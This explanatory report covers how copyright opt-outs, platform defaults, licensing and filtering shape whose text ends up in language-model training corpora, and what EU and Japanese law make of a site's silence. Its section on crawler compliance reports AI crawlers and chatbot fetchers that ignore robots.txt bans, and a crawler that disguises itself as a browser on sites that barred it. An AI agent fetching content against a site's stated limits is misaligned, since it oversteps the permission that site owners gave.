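# How copyright opt-outs and data licensing change whose perspectives language models learn

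## The claim and the background it needs

A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learns by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text in a very large body of writing. Its training corpus is the writing it learns from before its developers tune it to follow instructions. Developers measure a corpus in tokens, each a word or part of a word, and the largest public corpora contain trillions. Much of that text comes from web pages that people wrote without AI in mind.

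A publisher with AI in mind can post an opt-out, which is any statement forbidding developers to train AI on its text. It can also sell permission in a licensing deal, or do nothing and let the law determine what developers may do. The claim is that these choices change corpus composition, meaning the share of a corpus that comes from each language, region, genre or kind of source. A model trained on the changed corpus would then know different things and treat a different culture as normal.

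Longpre, Mahari and colleagues (2024) measured the refusals in *Consent in Crisis* by auditing 14,000 web domains behind three public corpora. They estimated that by April 2024, full restrictions covered about 5% of all tokens in C4, a widely used English corpus, and more than 28% of the tokens from its most actively maintained sources. Whether losses of that size can change the perspectives a model learns depends partly on what else developers do to the text.

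### How a training corpus is made

The work starts with a crawler, a program that visits web pages and copies them. OpenAI and Anthropic run their own, but building one at that scale takes money and expertise. Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024) note in *The FineWeb Datasets* that many corpora therefore start from Common Crawl, a free public archive that has collected snapshots of the web since 2007. Common Crawl's *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026) reports that one snapshot holds 2.14 billion pages from 40.2 million hosts, and that about a third of the pages are at addresses the crawler had never visited before. A snapshot doesn't sample pages in proportion to how much people read them. Common Crawl says highly ranked domains tend to be underrepresented because its crawler obeys robots.txt, the file that lists what crawlers may visit on a website, and limits its requests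 to spare the servers.

A crawled page arrives as code, with menus and adverts around the text. Software strips these away, and a small classifier then gives the page a language label and a confidence score. Dataset builders choose the minimum score for keeping a page. C4 includes a page only if its classifier put the probability of English at 0.99 or more, while FineWeb, which uses a different classifier, accepts 0.65 or more. For other languages, the classifier's set of labels matters more than the cut-off. Common Crawl uses a detector that recognises 160 languages, but people speak more than 7,000. *FineWeb2* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2025) explains that text in a language without a label either drops out or enters the corpus under another language's name.

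Deduplication removes near-copies. The FineWeb team broke each document into overlapping runs of five words and compared the runs, aiming to catch documents at least 75% alike. They kept one document at random from each cluster. Because deduplication keeps one copy, an article can still enter a corpus through one of the web's many mirrors and aggregators even when its original publisher has opted out.

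Filters then discard documents that look low-quality. Some apply simple rules, such as C4's, which dropped every line that did not end in a punctuation mark. Others are classifiers trained to tell favoured sources, such as Wikipedia, from ordinary web text, and newer ones use a language model to grade each page. *Data Caricatures* (2025), a study of African American Language in training corpora, evaluated sixteen filters, including several of each of these last two types. By FineWeb's own figures, about 36 trillion tokens remained after the language check and basic cleaning, 20 trillion after deduplication, and 15 trillion at the end.

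To decide what to throw away at each step, Penedo and colleagues trained small models that differed only in their data and compared the models' average scores on eight English benchmarks of knowledge and common sense. Quality here means usefulness for those tests. A page's viewpoint was not a criterion, though the filtering may well affect which viewpoints remain.

In the last step, mixing, developers set how much each source contributes, and they can repeat the sources they value. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) reports that GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, took 60% of its training data from filtered Common Crawl, 22% from pages that Reddit users had linked to, 8% from each of two book collections and 3% from English Wikipedia. Current recipes are more elaborate. *K2-V2* (2025) describes an open model whose developers cleaned 99 Common Crawl snapshots and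 then built a "best of web" subset by keeping only about 22% of the documents that had passed the cleaning. A developer who loses one newspaper to an opt-out can give the remaining newspapers more weight, so the same opt-out can affect two corpora differently.

Companies often treat these recipes as trade secrets. Outsiders can therefore trace the path from refusal to corpus only where someone has published the corpus, and a handful of names come up repeatedly:

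- C4, the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, is English text from a single snapshot of April 2019, with 365 million documents and 156 billion tokens.
- FineWeb is 15 trillion tokens of English from 96 snapshots.
- FineWeb-Edu is the 1.3 trillion tokens of FineWeb that a classifier rated as educational.
- FineWeb2 covers the other languages, starting from the roughly 60% of documents that failed FineWeb's test for English, and holds 5 billion documents.

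### Low-resource languages

A low-resource language has little digital text available for training, however many people speak it. Swahili and Telugu each have tens of millions of speakers, but Penedo and colleagues found only limited text in either language in the earlier multilingual corpora they compared with FineWeb2. *DCAD-2000* (2025), which presents another multilingual dataset, counts 10 high-resource and 62 medium-resource languages among the 1,915 in FineWeb2, and nearly all the rest have very little text.

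The published version of FineWeb2 covers 1,868 pairs of language and script. Only 203 of them have 10,000 documents or more, and in 70% of the pairs more than half the documents come from sites connected with the Bible or Wikipedia. A model can learn some grammar and vocabulary from such a corpus, but not much about how the speakers argue, joke or report the news.

Errors in language identification also affect small languages more. Suppose a classifier mistakes one page in 10,000 of a large language for a small neighbouring one. If the large language has a billion pages, 100,000 of them will be mislabelled. If the small language has 10,000 real pages, about 91% of its corpus will then be in the wrong language. Penedo and colleagues report that false positives sometimes account for more than 90% of the data. For the affected languages, they keep a document only if it contains words common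 in that language and rare elsewhere, or if its web address points to the language. Document counts can therefore overstate how much text a low-resource language has, which makes any loss from refusals harder to measure.

### Why a voice may be missing

Text can be missing from training data in at least three ways, and they call for different remedies.

The text may never have been digitised. Communities with a mainly oral tradition leave little for a crawler to copy, and a crawler can't copy books that no one has scanned. Other text is online, but the crawler has not found it. Common Crawl asks speakers of languages other than English to send in the addresses of sites they know, and adds these to the list it starts crawling from. By 2025, it had received 266 contributions from 67 people and added over 4,700 addresses. That number is small compared with the two billion pages it crawls each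 month, but it could make a large difference for a language with only a few hundred known documents.

A filter may have removed the text. C4's makers removed every document containing any word from a list of "bad" words, to keep out obscene and hateful material. Dodge and colleagues sorted the documents with a statistical model of dialect and found that the filter removed 42% of those in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6.2% of those in White-aligned English. The dialect labels are estimates from a model trained on tweets, but the gap is too wide for labelling errors to explain. Only about 31% of the excluded documents they examined fell into groups with largely sexual content, and others concerned medicine, law and politics.

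Subtler filters also remove more of some groups' writing than others', though less obviously. Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024), in *AboutMe*, ran ten filters over 10.3 million websites whose owners had described themselves on an "about" page. One common set of rules removed 47% of pages from sites about women's fashion and 19% from sites about law. Removal rates varied much less by region, from 26% in Northern Europe to 31% in Eastern Asia. They also found that language identification can discard English pages from outside the English-speaking countries, because it treats each page as being in only one language. *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (2024) describes a test in which a copy of GPT-3's quality filter gave higher scores to high-school newspaper articles from schools in wealthier, better-educated and urban areas.

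African languages lose text in the same way. *SomaliWeb v1* (2026) scores pages by their resemblance to Somali Wikipedia and acknowledges that this marks down local news, which is full of Somali names. For *MzansiText and MzansiLM* (2026), a corpus and model for South Africa's languages, filtering removed 22.9% of the deduplicated text. Some of that was surely rubbish, but we can't tell from the percentage alone how much was worth keeping.

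Text may also be missing because its owner refused permission or sold the right to another developer. In these cases the text exists in digital form, a crawler could reach it, and the filters would let it through. Only this kind of absence can support the claim about opt-outs and licensing, because the text would be in the corpus if the owner allowed it. An opt-out by a Somali news site changes nothing if the filter would have discarded the site's text anyway.

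The distinction matters because filters remove much more text than refusals do in the corpora that researchers can inspect. The word list alone cut C4 from 198 billion tokens to 156 billion, a loss of about a fifth, while refusals covered about 5% of what remained. FineWeb-Edu leaves out more than nine tenths of FineWeb and favours pages on education, history and politics over pages on entertainment, business and travel, a shift that publishers did not request. Anyone who finds a community thinly represented in a model has to rule out filtering before blaming copyright.

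### Where the idea came from

The suspicion that copyright affects whose words AI learns from predates today's chatbots. Levendowski (2018) set it out in *How Copyright Law Can Fix Artificial Intelligence's Implicit Bias Problem*, a *Washington Law Review* article, when legal writers on AI bias had paid little attention to copyright.

Levendowski starts from the fact that training requires copies, and copying protected works without permission carries a legal risk. A large company can avoid the risk by running a platform whose users supply the data or by buying what it needs. A newcomer can do neither, so it turns to what she calls "biased, low-friction data", which is easy to obtain and unlikely to provoke a lawsuit. Her standard example is the archive of 1.6 million emails from Enron, the Texas energy company that collapsed amid a fraud investigation, which a US regulator put online in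 2003. Former employees were unlikely to sue, so the emails became a popular training set, although Enron's staff are a poor sample of how people write. Books out of copyright pose no legal risk, but in 2018 these were mostly books published before 1923, from a literary canon she describes as "wealthier, whiter, and more Western" than today's. Wikipedia is free to reuse under its licence, but a 2011 survey found that 8.5% of its editors were women.

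Levendowski's remedy was fair use, the American doctrine that excuses some copying without permission. If courts applied it to training, developers could add protected works to dilute the biased ones. She acknowledged that protected works were not neutral. Her opening example was word2vec, a Google tool that represents words based on the words that appear near them. Google had negotiated licences for the news corpus used to train it, yet the tool still placed "woman" in the same relation to "homemaker" as "man" to "computer programmer".

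The article is best read as history. It relies on examples and does not measure how copyright altered any corpus, and it deals mostly with gender and race in American systems, hardly at all with the world's languages. Part of it is also out of date. C4 was built from a web snapshot taken ten months after the article appeared, and Dodge and colleagues found the *New York Times*, the *Los Angeles Times* and Al Jazeera among the best-represented websites in the finished corpus. Its makers had taken text from the open web, including copyrighted text, instead of keeping to old books and stray emails. The friction that Levendowski described, a developer's fear of being sued, had done little to stop them. Opt-outs aimed at AI could restore that friction, this time through publishers' stated wishes.

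### The claim in four premises

Put in full, the modern version of the claim needs four things to be true.

1. Opt-outs and licensing deals fall unevenly on the world's text, covering much more of some languages, regions or genres than of others.
2. Developers honour the opt-outs, or courts and regulators make them do so.
3. The composition of the training corpus changes as a result.
4. The change shows in what models say: in the facts they know, or in their cultural default, the values, facts and customs they assume when the user has named no culture.

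Any of these can fail while the others hold, so each needs its own evidence. If all kinds of sources opted out at the same rate, the corpus would shrink but keep the same mix. If some opted out more than others but developers ignored them, the corpus would not change. Longpre and colleagues warn of lost diversity only if restrictions are "respected or enforced", and they note that robots.txt is not legally enforceable. Even if crawlers comply, the mix might stay much the same when copies survive on other sites, filters would have removed the text anyway, or the developer reweights what is left.

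The step from a changed corpus to changed behaviour is the hardest to establish. The composition of a corpus certainly can matter. Penedo and colleagues trained two otherwise identical models, one on FineWeb and one on FineWeb-Edu, a version filtered for educational content. The FineWeb model scored 46% on ARC, a set of school science questions, and the FineWeb-Edu model scored 57%. But the educational filter changed the corpus far more drastically than any recorded wave of opt-outs, and its makers tuned it with such tests in mind.

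These early studies offer weaker evidence about attitudes. Dodge and colleagues tested a model trained on C4 with 294,000 paired questions and found that it tended to link "Jewish" with favourable descriptions and "Arab" with unfavourable ones. C4 showed a similar pattern, since 73.2% of the emotionally charged words in paragraphs mentioning "Jewish" were positive, compared with 65.7% for "Arab". The researchers say this does not prove that the corpus caused the model's bias. But the 7.5-point gap was only 4.5 points in C4's *New York Times* articles and absent in its Al Jazeera articles, which suggests that it could matter which of the two sources a corpus loses.

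## What an opt-out is and who sets it

Most opt-outs from AI training are a few lines in a website's robots.txt file. Site owners have used the format since 1994, at first mainly to spare their servers. Calvano (2025), in *AI Bots and Robots.txt*, reports that 94% of 12 million websites had such a file in July 2025. A short one might look like this:

```
User-agent: GPTBot
Disallow: /

User-agent: *
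Disallow: /archives/
```

GPTBot, in the first line, is the crawler that OpenAI uses to collect training data. The second line bars it from every address that begins with a slash, which means the whole site. The asterisk stands for all crawlers that the file does not name, and the last line bars them from the archives only. Anthropic's ClaudeBot has no entry here, so it may copy everything except the archives for training. Without the last two lines, it could copy the archives too, because crawlers may copy anything that no rule forbids.

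A crawler with its own entry ignores the asterisk entry. If the owner added an entry for Googlebot, Google's search crawler, with the single rule "Allow: /", Googlebot could enter the archives too. In *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO*, Mehri, Ebadi and colleagues (2026) applied these rules to the websites of 600 young software companies. They quote the official standard, under which the rules "are not a form of access authorization". A robots.txt file is a request, and whoever runs the crawler decides whether to comply.

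Owners also need to know which crawlers to address. Liu, Luo and colleagues (2025) compiled 24 names of AI-related crawlers in *Somesite I Used To Crawl*. Of the 203 professional artists they surveyed, 59% had never heard of robots.txt. As *Putting GenAI on Notice* (2025) points out, an owner who doesn't know that a crawler exists can block it only by blocking all crawlers, including those of search engines.

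CCBot, Common Crawl's crawler, is easy to overlook. If a site blocks GPTBot but allows CCBot, its content remains available to any developer who builds a corpus from Common Crawl's archive. In *The Odyssey of robots.txt Governance*, Cui, Zha and colleagues examined 582,281 robots.txt files and found 5,880 cases in which the rules for an AI company's crawler conflicted with the rules for CCBot.

### Training and search

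The large AI companies now use different crawler names for different purposes. OpenAI uses GPTBot to gather training data, OAI-SearchBot to build a search index, and ChatGPT-User to fetch a page when somebody asks the chatbot about it. Site owners cannot check whether these descriptions are accurate, but if they are, only GPTBot affects the training corpus. Google-Extended has no crawler of its own. Site owners list it in robots.txt to keep their pages out of some of Google's AI models, while Googlebot continues to copy those pages for search.

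Owners who refuse training usually want to stay in search results. Of the 569 sites whose rules Mehri and colleagues could read, 18 blocked at least one training crawler, and 15 of those 18 allowed every AI search crawler. Sites that refuse may still lose readers. PPC Land's *Cloudflare blocks opaque AI crawlers from sites that disallow training* (2026) cites research from Rutgers Business School and the Wharton School in which news publishers that blocked AI crawlers lost roughly 7% of their weekly traffic within six weeks.

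### Other ways to refuse

A rule in robots.txt covers access to a page but not what the crawler's operator may do with the text afterwards. Cloudflare, whose network handles traffic for more than a fifth of the web, introduced Content Signals in September 2025 to fill that gap. The owner adds a line such as "Content-Signal: search=yes, ai-train=no" to robots.txt. A third signal, ai-input, covers the use of a page as material for an AI answer. Because the line refers to uses, it can apply to crawlers the owner has never heard of. But it doesn't prevent copying, so it works only if operators follow it when they use the copies. Google had not said at launch that it would follow the signals, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Cloudflare Tries To Give Sites A Way To Block Google AI Overviews*.

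The TDM Reservation Protocol, or TDMRep, lets rightsholders opt out under a European rule that allows anyone to mine text by computer unless the rightsholder has reserved that use. A site sets a field called "tdm-reservation" to 1 in a separate file, in the header that its server sends with each page, or in the page's own code. It can also link to a policy. An owner can therefore reserve one page and leave the next one free, but the value 1 covers text and data mining in general, not AI training specifically. Few sites use it. Xue (2024), in *A Further Look Into the Prevalence of Various ML Opt–Out Protocols*, found the reservation in the headers of 412 out of 31.5 million page records from late 2023. *AI preferences and opt-out signals*, a newer count by IPTC, the news industry's technical standards body, covers about 500 publishers. Of those that blocked GPTBot, 4% also had a TDMRep file.

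Terms of service can include any condition a lawyer can draft, such as allowing academic research, forbidding commercial training or setting a price. But every site words them differently and a simple crawler doesn't read them, so a developer who wanted to comply would need people or a language model to interpret millions of pages.

Network-level blocking works without the crawler's cooperation. The server, or a company such as Cloudflare that handles its traffic, recognises the crawler and returns an error or a puzzle instead of the page. Liu and colleagues tested for such blocking by visiting the 10,000 most popular websites twice, once as an ordinary browser and once under the names of two Anthropic crawlers. They inferred that 14% of the sites blocked the crawlers, and only 2% of those sites also restricted them explicitly in robots.txt. Studies based only on robots.txt therefore miss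 many blocks by popular sites.

Blocking can also refuse more than an owner intends. A site that blocks Googlebot disappears from Google's search results, so an owner who wants to refuse only training has to use a Google-Extended line in robots.txt instead. In August 2026 Cloudflare tried to combine blocking with robots.txt preferences. According to Cloudflare's *Say it once*, when an owner disallows training, Cloudflare adds a no-training preference to robots.txt and lets crawlers used for both search and training keep their access for search if their operators cooperate. It blocks the crawlers of operators that decline. PPC Land lists the requirements for cooperating, which include reporting to site owners which pages the operator made available for training.

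### Who writes the opt-outs

Many website owners have never edited their robots.txt, because the company that hosts the site or supplies its software generates the file. Lawenda tried to distinguish opt-outs set by owners from those set by these companies in *Who sets the consent signal?* (2026). In October 2026, Lawenda crawled every site that Common Crawl had recently recorded under the national domains of Poland, the Czech Republic, Slovakia, Hungary and Germany, and 3,445,751 of them responded. A site counted as opting out if it barred a named AI crawler from all its pages, carried "ai-train=no" or a TDMRep reservation, or gave a similar signal in one of a few standard places. A ban on all crawlers didn't count, because it doesn't mention AI.

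By this measure, 45,837 sites, or 1.3%, opted out. The rate ranged from 0.70% in Germany to 3.82% in the Czech Republic. In every country, at least 93% of opt-outs were made mainly through crawler rules and Content Signals in robots.txt. Fewer than 0.1% of sites refused in their terms of service. Longpre and colleagues had found that restrictive terms covered 45% of C4, but they counted by amount of text and included terms against crawling of any kind.

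To find out who had written each opt-out, Lawenda compared the robots.txt files with the templates of known platforms and then with one another, byte for byte. Platform and hosting defaults, which apply unless the site owner changes them, accounted for 78% of the Czech opt-outs and 71% of the Slovak ones, compared with 15% to 20% in the other three countries.

Nearly all the Czech and Slovak defaults came from one company, Shoptet, which runs online shops. Lawenda checked 25 of its shops in Common Crawl's archive. The line "search=yes, ai-train=no" appeared on 23 of them between their August and September 2026 captures, which is consistent with a single software update. A trial shop that Lawenda opened in November had the same values already selected. Without this template, the Czech opt-out rate would drop from 3.82% to 0.84% and the Slovak rate from 2.94% to 0.88%. In a statistical comparison,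 the platforms that sites use accounted for 90% of the Czech gap with Germany and 84% of the Slovak gap.

Far more sites carry an opt-out when it is the default than when owners must switch it on. Shoptet and IdoSell, which run online shops for merchants, both block AI crawlers unless the merchant decides otherwise. The opt-out was present on 60% to 67% of Shoptet's Czech, Slovak and Hungarian shops and on 95% of IdoSell's Polish shops. Cloudflare offers a ready-made robots.txt that owners must switch on, and at most 2.1% of the sites behind its network used it. The figure for the equivalent switch at Squarespace, a website builder, was 0.19%.

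Even outside the Czech and Slovak lists, few opt-outs seem to be the site owner's own work. Files unique to one site made up 42% to 58% of opt-outs in Poland, Hungary and Germany, but 43% of such files looked machine-generated. When Lawenda ignored trivial differences such as the site's own name, only 0.23% to 0.44% of sites had an opt-out file unlike any other. Popular sites opt out much more often. Of the 131 German sites among the world's 10,000 most popular, 31.3% did.

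Lawenda counted sites rather than words, so a shop with forty product pages counts as much in these percentages as a newspaper with a million articles, and 3.82% of Czech sites could hold much more or much less than 3.82% of Czech text. Product descriptions probably contribute little to the perspectives a model learns. If so, the Shoptet default matters less to corpus composition than its share of opt-outs suggests. Lawenda says such defaults could reduce the text available in smaller languages, but did not measure this. The survey also could not detect network-level blocks.

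### Why the lists miss refusals

Lists of sites drawn from Common Crawl underrepresent sites that block its crawler, CCBot. Common Crawl obeys robots.txt, so those sites rarely enter the archive.

Lawenda could measure this bias in Slovakia because the registry there publishes the name of every registered domain. Lawenda drew 10,000 of the 493,505 domains at random, and 7,787 responded. The opt-out rate was 2.94% among the responding sites that Common Crawl had recorded, 4.78% among those it had not, and 4.30% overall, so counting only the recorded sites understates the Slovak rate by about a third. Blocks on CCBot account for the difference, since 2.75% of the unrecorded sites had one, compared with 0.35% of the recorded sites. Lawenda found no clear difference between the two groups in opt-outs that don't mention CCBot.

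Platform defaults made up 30% of the opt-outs in the registry sample, compared with 71% in the Common Crawl sample, and individual files made up 47%. Common Crawl's list had left out many of the more deliberate refusals. This problem should affect the audit of C4 by Longpre and colleagues less, because C4's snapshot dates from 2019, before sites had much reason to block CCBot over AI.

### Whether a default is anyone's decision

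Lawenda uses the term "delegated consent" for an opt-out that a platform sets for its users. This is arguably a kind of consent, since Shoptet's customers can see the setting and change it. About 1% of the shops carry a line permitting every use, so a few owners have evidently looked at the setting. The rest may have agreed with the default or never noticed it.

Inattention probably explains why most sites leave optional opt-out settings off. Liu and colleagues found that 75% of the artists they surveyed wanted to disallow AI crawlers when given the choice. But when they checked 293 artists' websites on Squarespace, where opting out takes one click, only 17% had done so. Lawenda found a rate of 0.19% among Squarespace sites in general, so people with a strong motive do opt out more often.

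The absence of an opt-out may not be a deliberate choice either. A site on a platform that doesn't add one stays open to AI crawlers, and its owner may have thought about it no more than a Shoptet merchant did. Even a deliberate setting may not be the author's choice, because site owners often don't hold the copyright in what they publish. It is legally unsettled whether a default counts as the rightsholder's decision.

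Cloudflare has already changed the default it sets for new customers. In July 2026 Lee and Becker, in *Your site, your rules*, announced that new sites would block training crawlers by default on pages with adverts. PPC Land reports that under the plan as of late August, new customers who say they earn money from advertising start with training disallowed, while everyone else starts with no restrictions. If most customers keep the default, commercial sites will opt out more often than personal or charitable ones, whatever their owners think about AI.

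An opt-out has the same effect on a corpus whoever wrote it, because a crawler reads the same line either way. But who wrote it matters when judging whether publishers' choices are changing what models learn. For the Czech and Slovak web, it would be more accurate to call it Shoptet's choice, which the company could reverse in its next update.

### Whether crawlers obey

Liu and colleagues tested whether AI crawlers obey robots.txt by setting up two websites, one that barred all crawlers with an asterisk and another that barred AI crawlers by name. Over six months from September 2024, nine AI crawlers visited without prompting, and seven obeyed, including GPTBot, ClaudeBot and CCBot. Bytespider, from TikTok's owner ByteDance, requested robots.txt and then ignored it. ChatGPT-User visited once and did not request the file.

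Crawlers that fetch pages for chatbot users obeyed robots.txt much less often. Liu and colleagues prompted add-on apps in ChatGPT's store to visit the sites and identified 23 outside crawlers that the apps used. Twenty never requested robots.txt, and only one fetched it and obeyed. ChatGPT's own fetcher complied in this test, but Cui and colleagues later found it opening forbidden pages on a server they controlled. According to PPC Land, OpenAI removed the promise to follow robots.txt from its description of ChatGPT-User in December 2025, reasoning that a fetch at a user's request isn't automated crawling.

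Mehri and colleagues summarise a 2025 experiment in which Kim and colleagues varied the robots.txt files on their own servers. Compliance differed by type of crawler and fell as the rules became stricter. This is discouraging for opt-outs, since a ban on the whole site is the strictest possible rule.

In *Identifying AI Web Scrapers Using Canary Tokens*, Seiden, Kim and colleagues (2026) built 20 websites that showed each visiting crawler different invented details, such as a person's home town. When a chatbot repeated a detail, they knew which crawler had supplied it. They then barred all crawlers through robots.txt, and 12 of 18 chatbots continued to return the sites' content. They stress that the crawlers may not have disobeyed the ban, because the content was already in search indexes. Ten of the 18 chatbots had used text gathered by the crawlers of Google, Bing or Brave, so a site owner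 might have to leave search engines altogether to keep text out of those chatbots. These findings apply to what chatbots look up, which is separate from what models learned in training.

Cui and colleagues sought more direct evidence about training by testing whether models could reproduce 2,622 sentences taken from websites. Closed models had memorised 382 of them and open models 93. For some sites that barred AI crawlers, the output was nearly identical to the original article. The models must have learned this text somewhere, but the test can't show whether a crawler broke a rule, copied the page before the rule existed or found the article on another site.

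These experiments support a limited version of the second premise, that developers honour opt-outs. The declared training crawlers of the largest American companies mostly obey them, at least on the small test sites where researchers have watched. But researchers can recognise a crawler only if it gives its name or comes from a known address, and six of the 18 chatbots in the study by Seiden and colleagues obtained text through visitors that presented themselves as ordinary browsers. *terms.txt* (2026) reports that in August 2025 Cloudflare caught the AI search company Perplexity doing this on sites that had barred its declared crawler. A developer could collect training data the same way, and the site could not tell from its logs that the visitor was a crawler.

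### Text copied before the opt-out

Even if every crawler followed robots.txt, most text collected before a site opted out would remain in existing copies. A crawler checks robots.txt when it visits, and a rule added later has no effect on the copies it already holds. *terms.txt* notes, citing an audit by Longpre and colleagues, that restrictions on AI crawlers were almost nonexistent in April 2023. By then, Common Crawl had been collecting pages for some sixteen years, and anyone can still build a corpus from its older snapshots. Cui and colleagues found text in FineWeb from sites that now forbid AI training. Because FineWeb was built from 96 Common Crawl snapshots, one would expect it to contain such text even if Common Crawl's crawler, CCBot, never broke a rule.

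Removing such text requires retroactive filtering. A developer fetches the current robots.txt of each site in the corpus and deletes all documents from sites that now opt out, including documents from before they opted out. The developers of Apertus, an open Swiss model, did this. Longpre and colleagues calculated that C4 would lose about 5% if a developer applied the rules of April 2024 to its text from 2019. The C4 that people download still includes that text. The result also depends on the day of the check, because sites both add and remove restrictions. Liu and colleagues noticed some popular sites removing theirs, probably in part because they had signed licensing deals.

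Without retroactive filtering, an opt-out mainly affects new writing. A model might be trained on a newspaper's reporting up to 2023 and almost nothing from it afterwards, so the newspaper's share of the training data would shrink gradually as the rest of the corpus grew. Even this effect depends on the opt-out naming the right crawler. Among the sites in Lawenda's survey that refused AI crawlers by name, only 18% in Hungary and 53% in Poland also blocked CCBot, Common Crawl's crawler. The others continue to supply new text to Common Crawl.

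Under a proposed format called ai.txt, software is supposed to check a site's ai.txt file each time it downloads an image or other media for training, so a change to the file would also apply to links that a developer had already collected. This can't help with a text corpus, which stores the words themselves, and IPTC found the file at only three of the publishers it checked.

In September 2025, Common Crawl (2025) began publishing a registry of every legal request it has received to exclude a publisher's material. It said many users of its data did not know about these requests. The registry covers publishers who wrote to Common Crawl, whether or not they also edited robots.txt. Developers can use it to filter their data, but each developer still has to decide whether to delete the text.

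## What the law makes of silence

Under copyright law, silence normally counts as a refusal. Copyright arises as soon as somebody writes a text, without registration or a notice, and copying the text then requires permission. Training involves copying, which is generally illegal unless an exception allows it (Verfassungsblog, 2025). Some countries have a text-and-data-mining exception, which allows copying for computer analysis without permission. Others leave judges to decide whether the copying was fair. Nearly all the sites in Lawenda's survey had no opt-out, so these rules determine the legal status of most of the web.

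Copyright is also territorial, so the law of the country where the copying happens applies. Under the Berne Convention, which nearly every country has joined, Japanese copyright law, including its exceptions, applies to a Nigerian article copied in Japan. A developer that can choose where to put its servers can therefore choose, to some extent, whether the law treats a rights holder's silence as permission.

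| Where the copying happens | May a company train on text whose owner is silent? | May a non-commercial research group? | What an opt-out changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | Yes, as a rule | Yes | Stops companies, but not research organisations |
| Japan | Yes, as a rule | Yes, as a rule | Little |
| Singapore | Yes | Yes | Little, if the page stays open |
| United States | Often | Often, with a stronger case | Little |
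| United Kingdom | No | Yes | Nothing for research |
| Nigeria | Unclear | Probably | Unclear |
| Kenya, South Africa | Doubtful | Possibly | Unclear |

### The European rule

The European Union's 2019 copyright directive contains two exceptions for text and data mining. Article 3 lets research organisations and cultural heritage institutions copy anything they can lawfully access in order to mine it for scientific research. Rightsholders cannot opt out, and contract terms that forbid the copying have no effect. Article 4 lets anyone, including companies, copy lawfully accessible works for mining unless the rightsholder has expressly reserved that use. For works online, the reservation must take an appropriate form, "such as machine-readable means". The directive doesn't void contract terms that forbid copying under Article 4, and Lawenda notes that a website's terms may therefore rule it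 out too.

Lawyers have argued about whether Article 4 covers language models, since the directive predates ChatGPT. The directive defines mining as "any automated analytical technique aimed at analysing text and data in digital form" to generate information such as patterns and trends. Training fits that definition fairly well, but critics argue that legislators had in mind analysis that produces findings about texts, not software that writes competing texts.

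The question reached the EU's Court of Justice in *Like Company v Google*, a case that a Hungarian publisher brought over Google's Gemini chatbot. In November 2026, Advocate General Szpunar advised the court ahead of its ruling (*Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, 2026; summarised in the court's press release, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia*, 2026). He considers the questions about training hypothetical, because nothing shows that Google trained Gemini on the publisher's articles, and recommends that the court not answer them. For completeness, he adds that the mining exception does, as a rule, permit training on protected works.

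Szpunar reaches this view by treating the copying done for training as reproduction, which would need an exception. *Preserving balance in the EU digital single market* (Bonadio, 2026) argues that training as such is not reproduction, because the model encodes statistical patterns, and that even if it were, Article 4 would authorise it where no valid opt-out exists. For a silent website, the two arguments lead to the same result. But Szpunar's opinion does not bind the judges, who are still deliberating, and he describes some of his views on the hypothetical questions as provisional.

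The exception may also not cover text that a model has memorised. In November 2025 a regional court in Munich ruled against OpenAI over German song lyrics that its models could reproduce. The court held that the models contained copies of the lyrics and that the mining exception did not cover such copies.

Silence is treated differently when a chatbot looks up an article to answer a user. Google argued that publishers who leave articles freely accessible implicitly consent to this use. Szpunar rejected that argument, as Rijo (2026) reports in *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways*. One of his reasons, which Schrepel (2026) highlights in *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes*, is that a publisher may leave Google's bots unblocked only to keep its place in search results. If the court agrees with Szpunar on both points, a news site that says nothing will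 have allowed training but will not have consented to the reuse of its articles in chatbot answers.

Article 53(1)(c) of the EU's 2024 AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to have a policy for identifying and obeying opt-outs made under Article 4 of the Copyright Directive. A recital says this duty applies to any provider that offers a model in the EU, wherever it was trained. Recitals guide the interpretation of a law but aren't binding, so it is uncertain how far the duty covers copying done outside the EU.

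Providers must also publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of their training content. Scharrenberg and Sun (2025), in *Copyright Infringement by Large Language Models in the EU*, object that a label such as "web crawl" gives a rightsholder no way to check whether a developer respected an opt-out. The European Commission's template goes further by including a list of the top 10% of scraped domains by amount of content. A small site in a low-resource language would rarely be on that list, so its owner would still not know whether the developer had respected an opt-out.

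### What form an opt-out must take

Under Article 4, silence permits training, so an owner who objects must do so in a legally valid form. The five countries in Lawenda's survey define that form differently. In Germany, a reservation for online works is effective only if it is machine-readable. Polish law also requires metadata, while the Czech and Hungarian provisions specify machine-readable means. Slovak law doesn't require any particular form. A sentence at the bottom of a web page might therefore reserve an owner's rights in Slovakia but not in Germany.

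Courts have not settled whether an opt-out written in ordinary sentences is machine-readable. In the leading German case, a photographer sued LAION, a non-profit that had built a free dataset of captioned images. In 2024 the Regional Court of Hamburg remarked in passing that a statement in natural language might qualify. On appeal in December 2025, the Higher Regional Court said that the question was disputed and that the requirement was open to any technology. It listed robots.txt and the TDM Reservation Protocol among the forms under discussion. The Federal Court of Justice will rule on 17 December 2026, according to Zeitgeistish's *Fotos für KI-Training* (2026).

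The Hamburg appeal court also treated a reservation by an image agency as the photographer's own, because the agency held a licence from the photographer. This gives some support to opt-outs set by intermediaries, but less to those a web host adds by default, since the host usually holds no such licence from the writers.

Robots.txt has had mixed results in court. The Budapest Court of Appeal accepted it as a machine-readable objection in a case about a search engine. But in a dispute over a news monitoring service, the District Court of Amsterdam found a robots.txt file insufficient because it excluded only certain AI crawlers. If other courts follow Amsterdam, many existing opt-outs could fail against crawlers they don't name. Among the sites in Lawenda's survey that opted out through crawler rules, the share that named only one operator's crawlers ranged from 20% in Poland to 42% in Slovakia.

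The European Commission consulted on a list of accepted opt-out protocols from December 2025 to January 2026, but had not published one by October. Scharrenberg and Sun point out that the directive also doesn't define "lawfully accessible", so a developer cannot be sure whether breaking a site's terms of service makes its access unlawful.

### Japan and Singapore

Japan's Article 30-4 lets companies train on copyrighted works without asking and has no statutory opt-out. *Translators as Invisible Teachers of AI* (Yamada, 2026) lists the article's three conditions. The developer must not use the work to enjoy the thoughts or sentiments it expresses, must stay within what the purpose requires, and must not unreasonably harm the copyright holder's interests. Statistical analysis of a newspaper generally meets the first condition, since nobody is reading it for its content.

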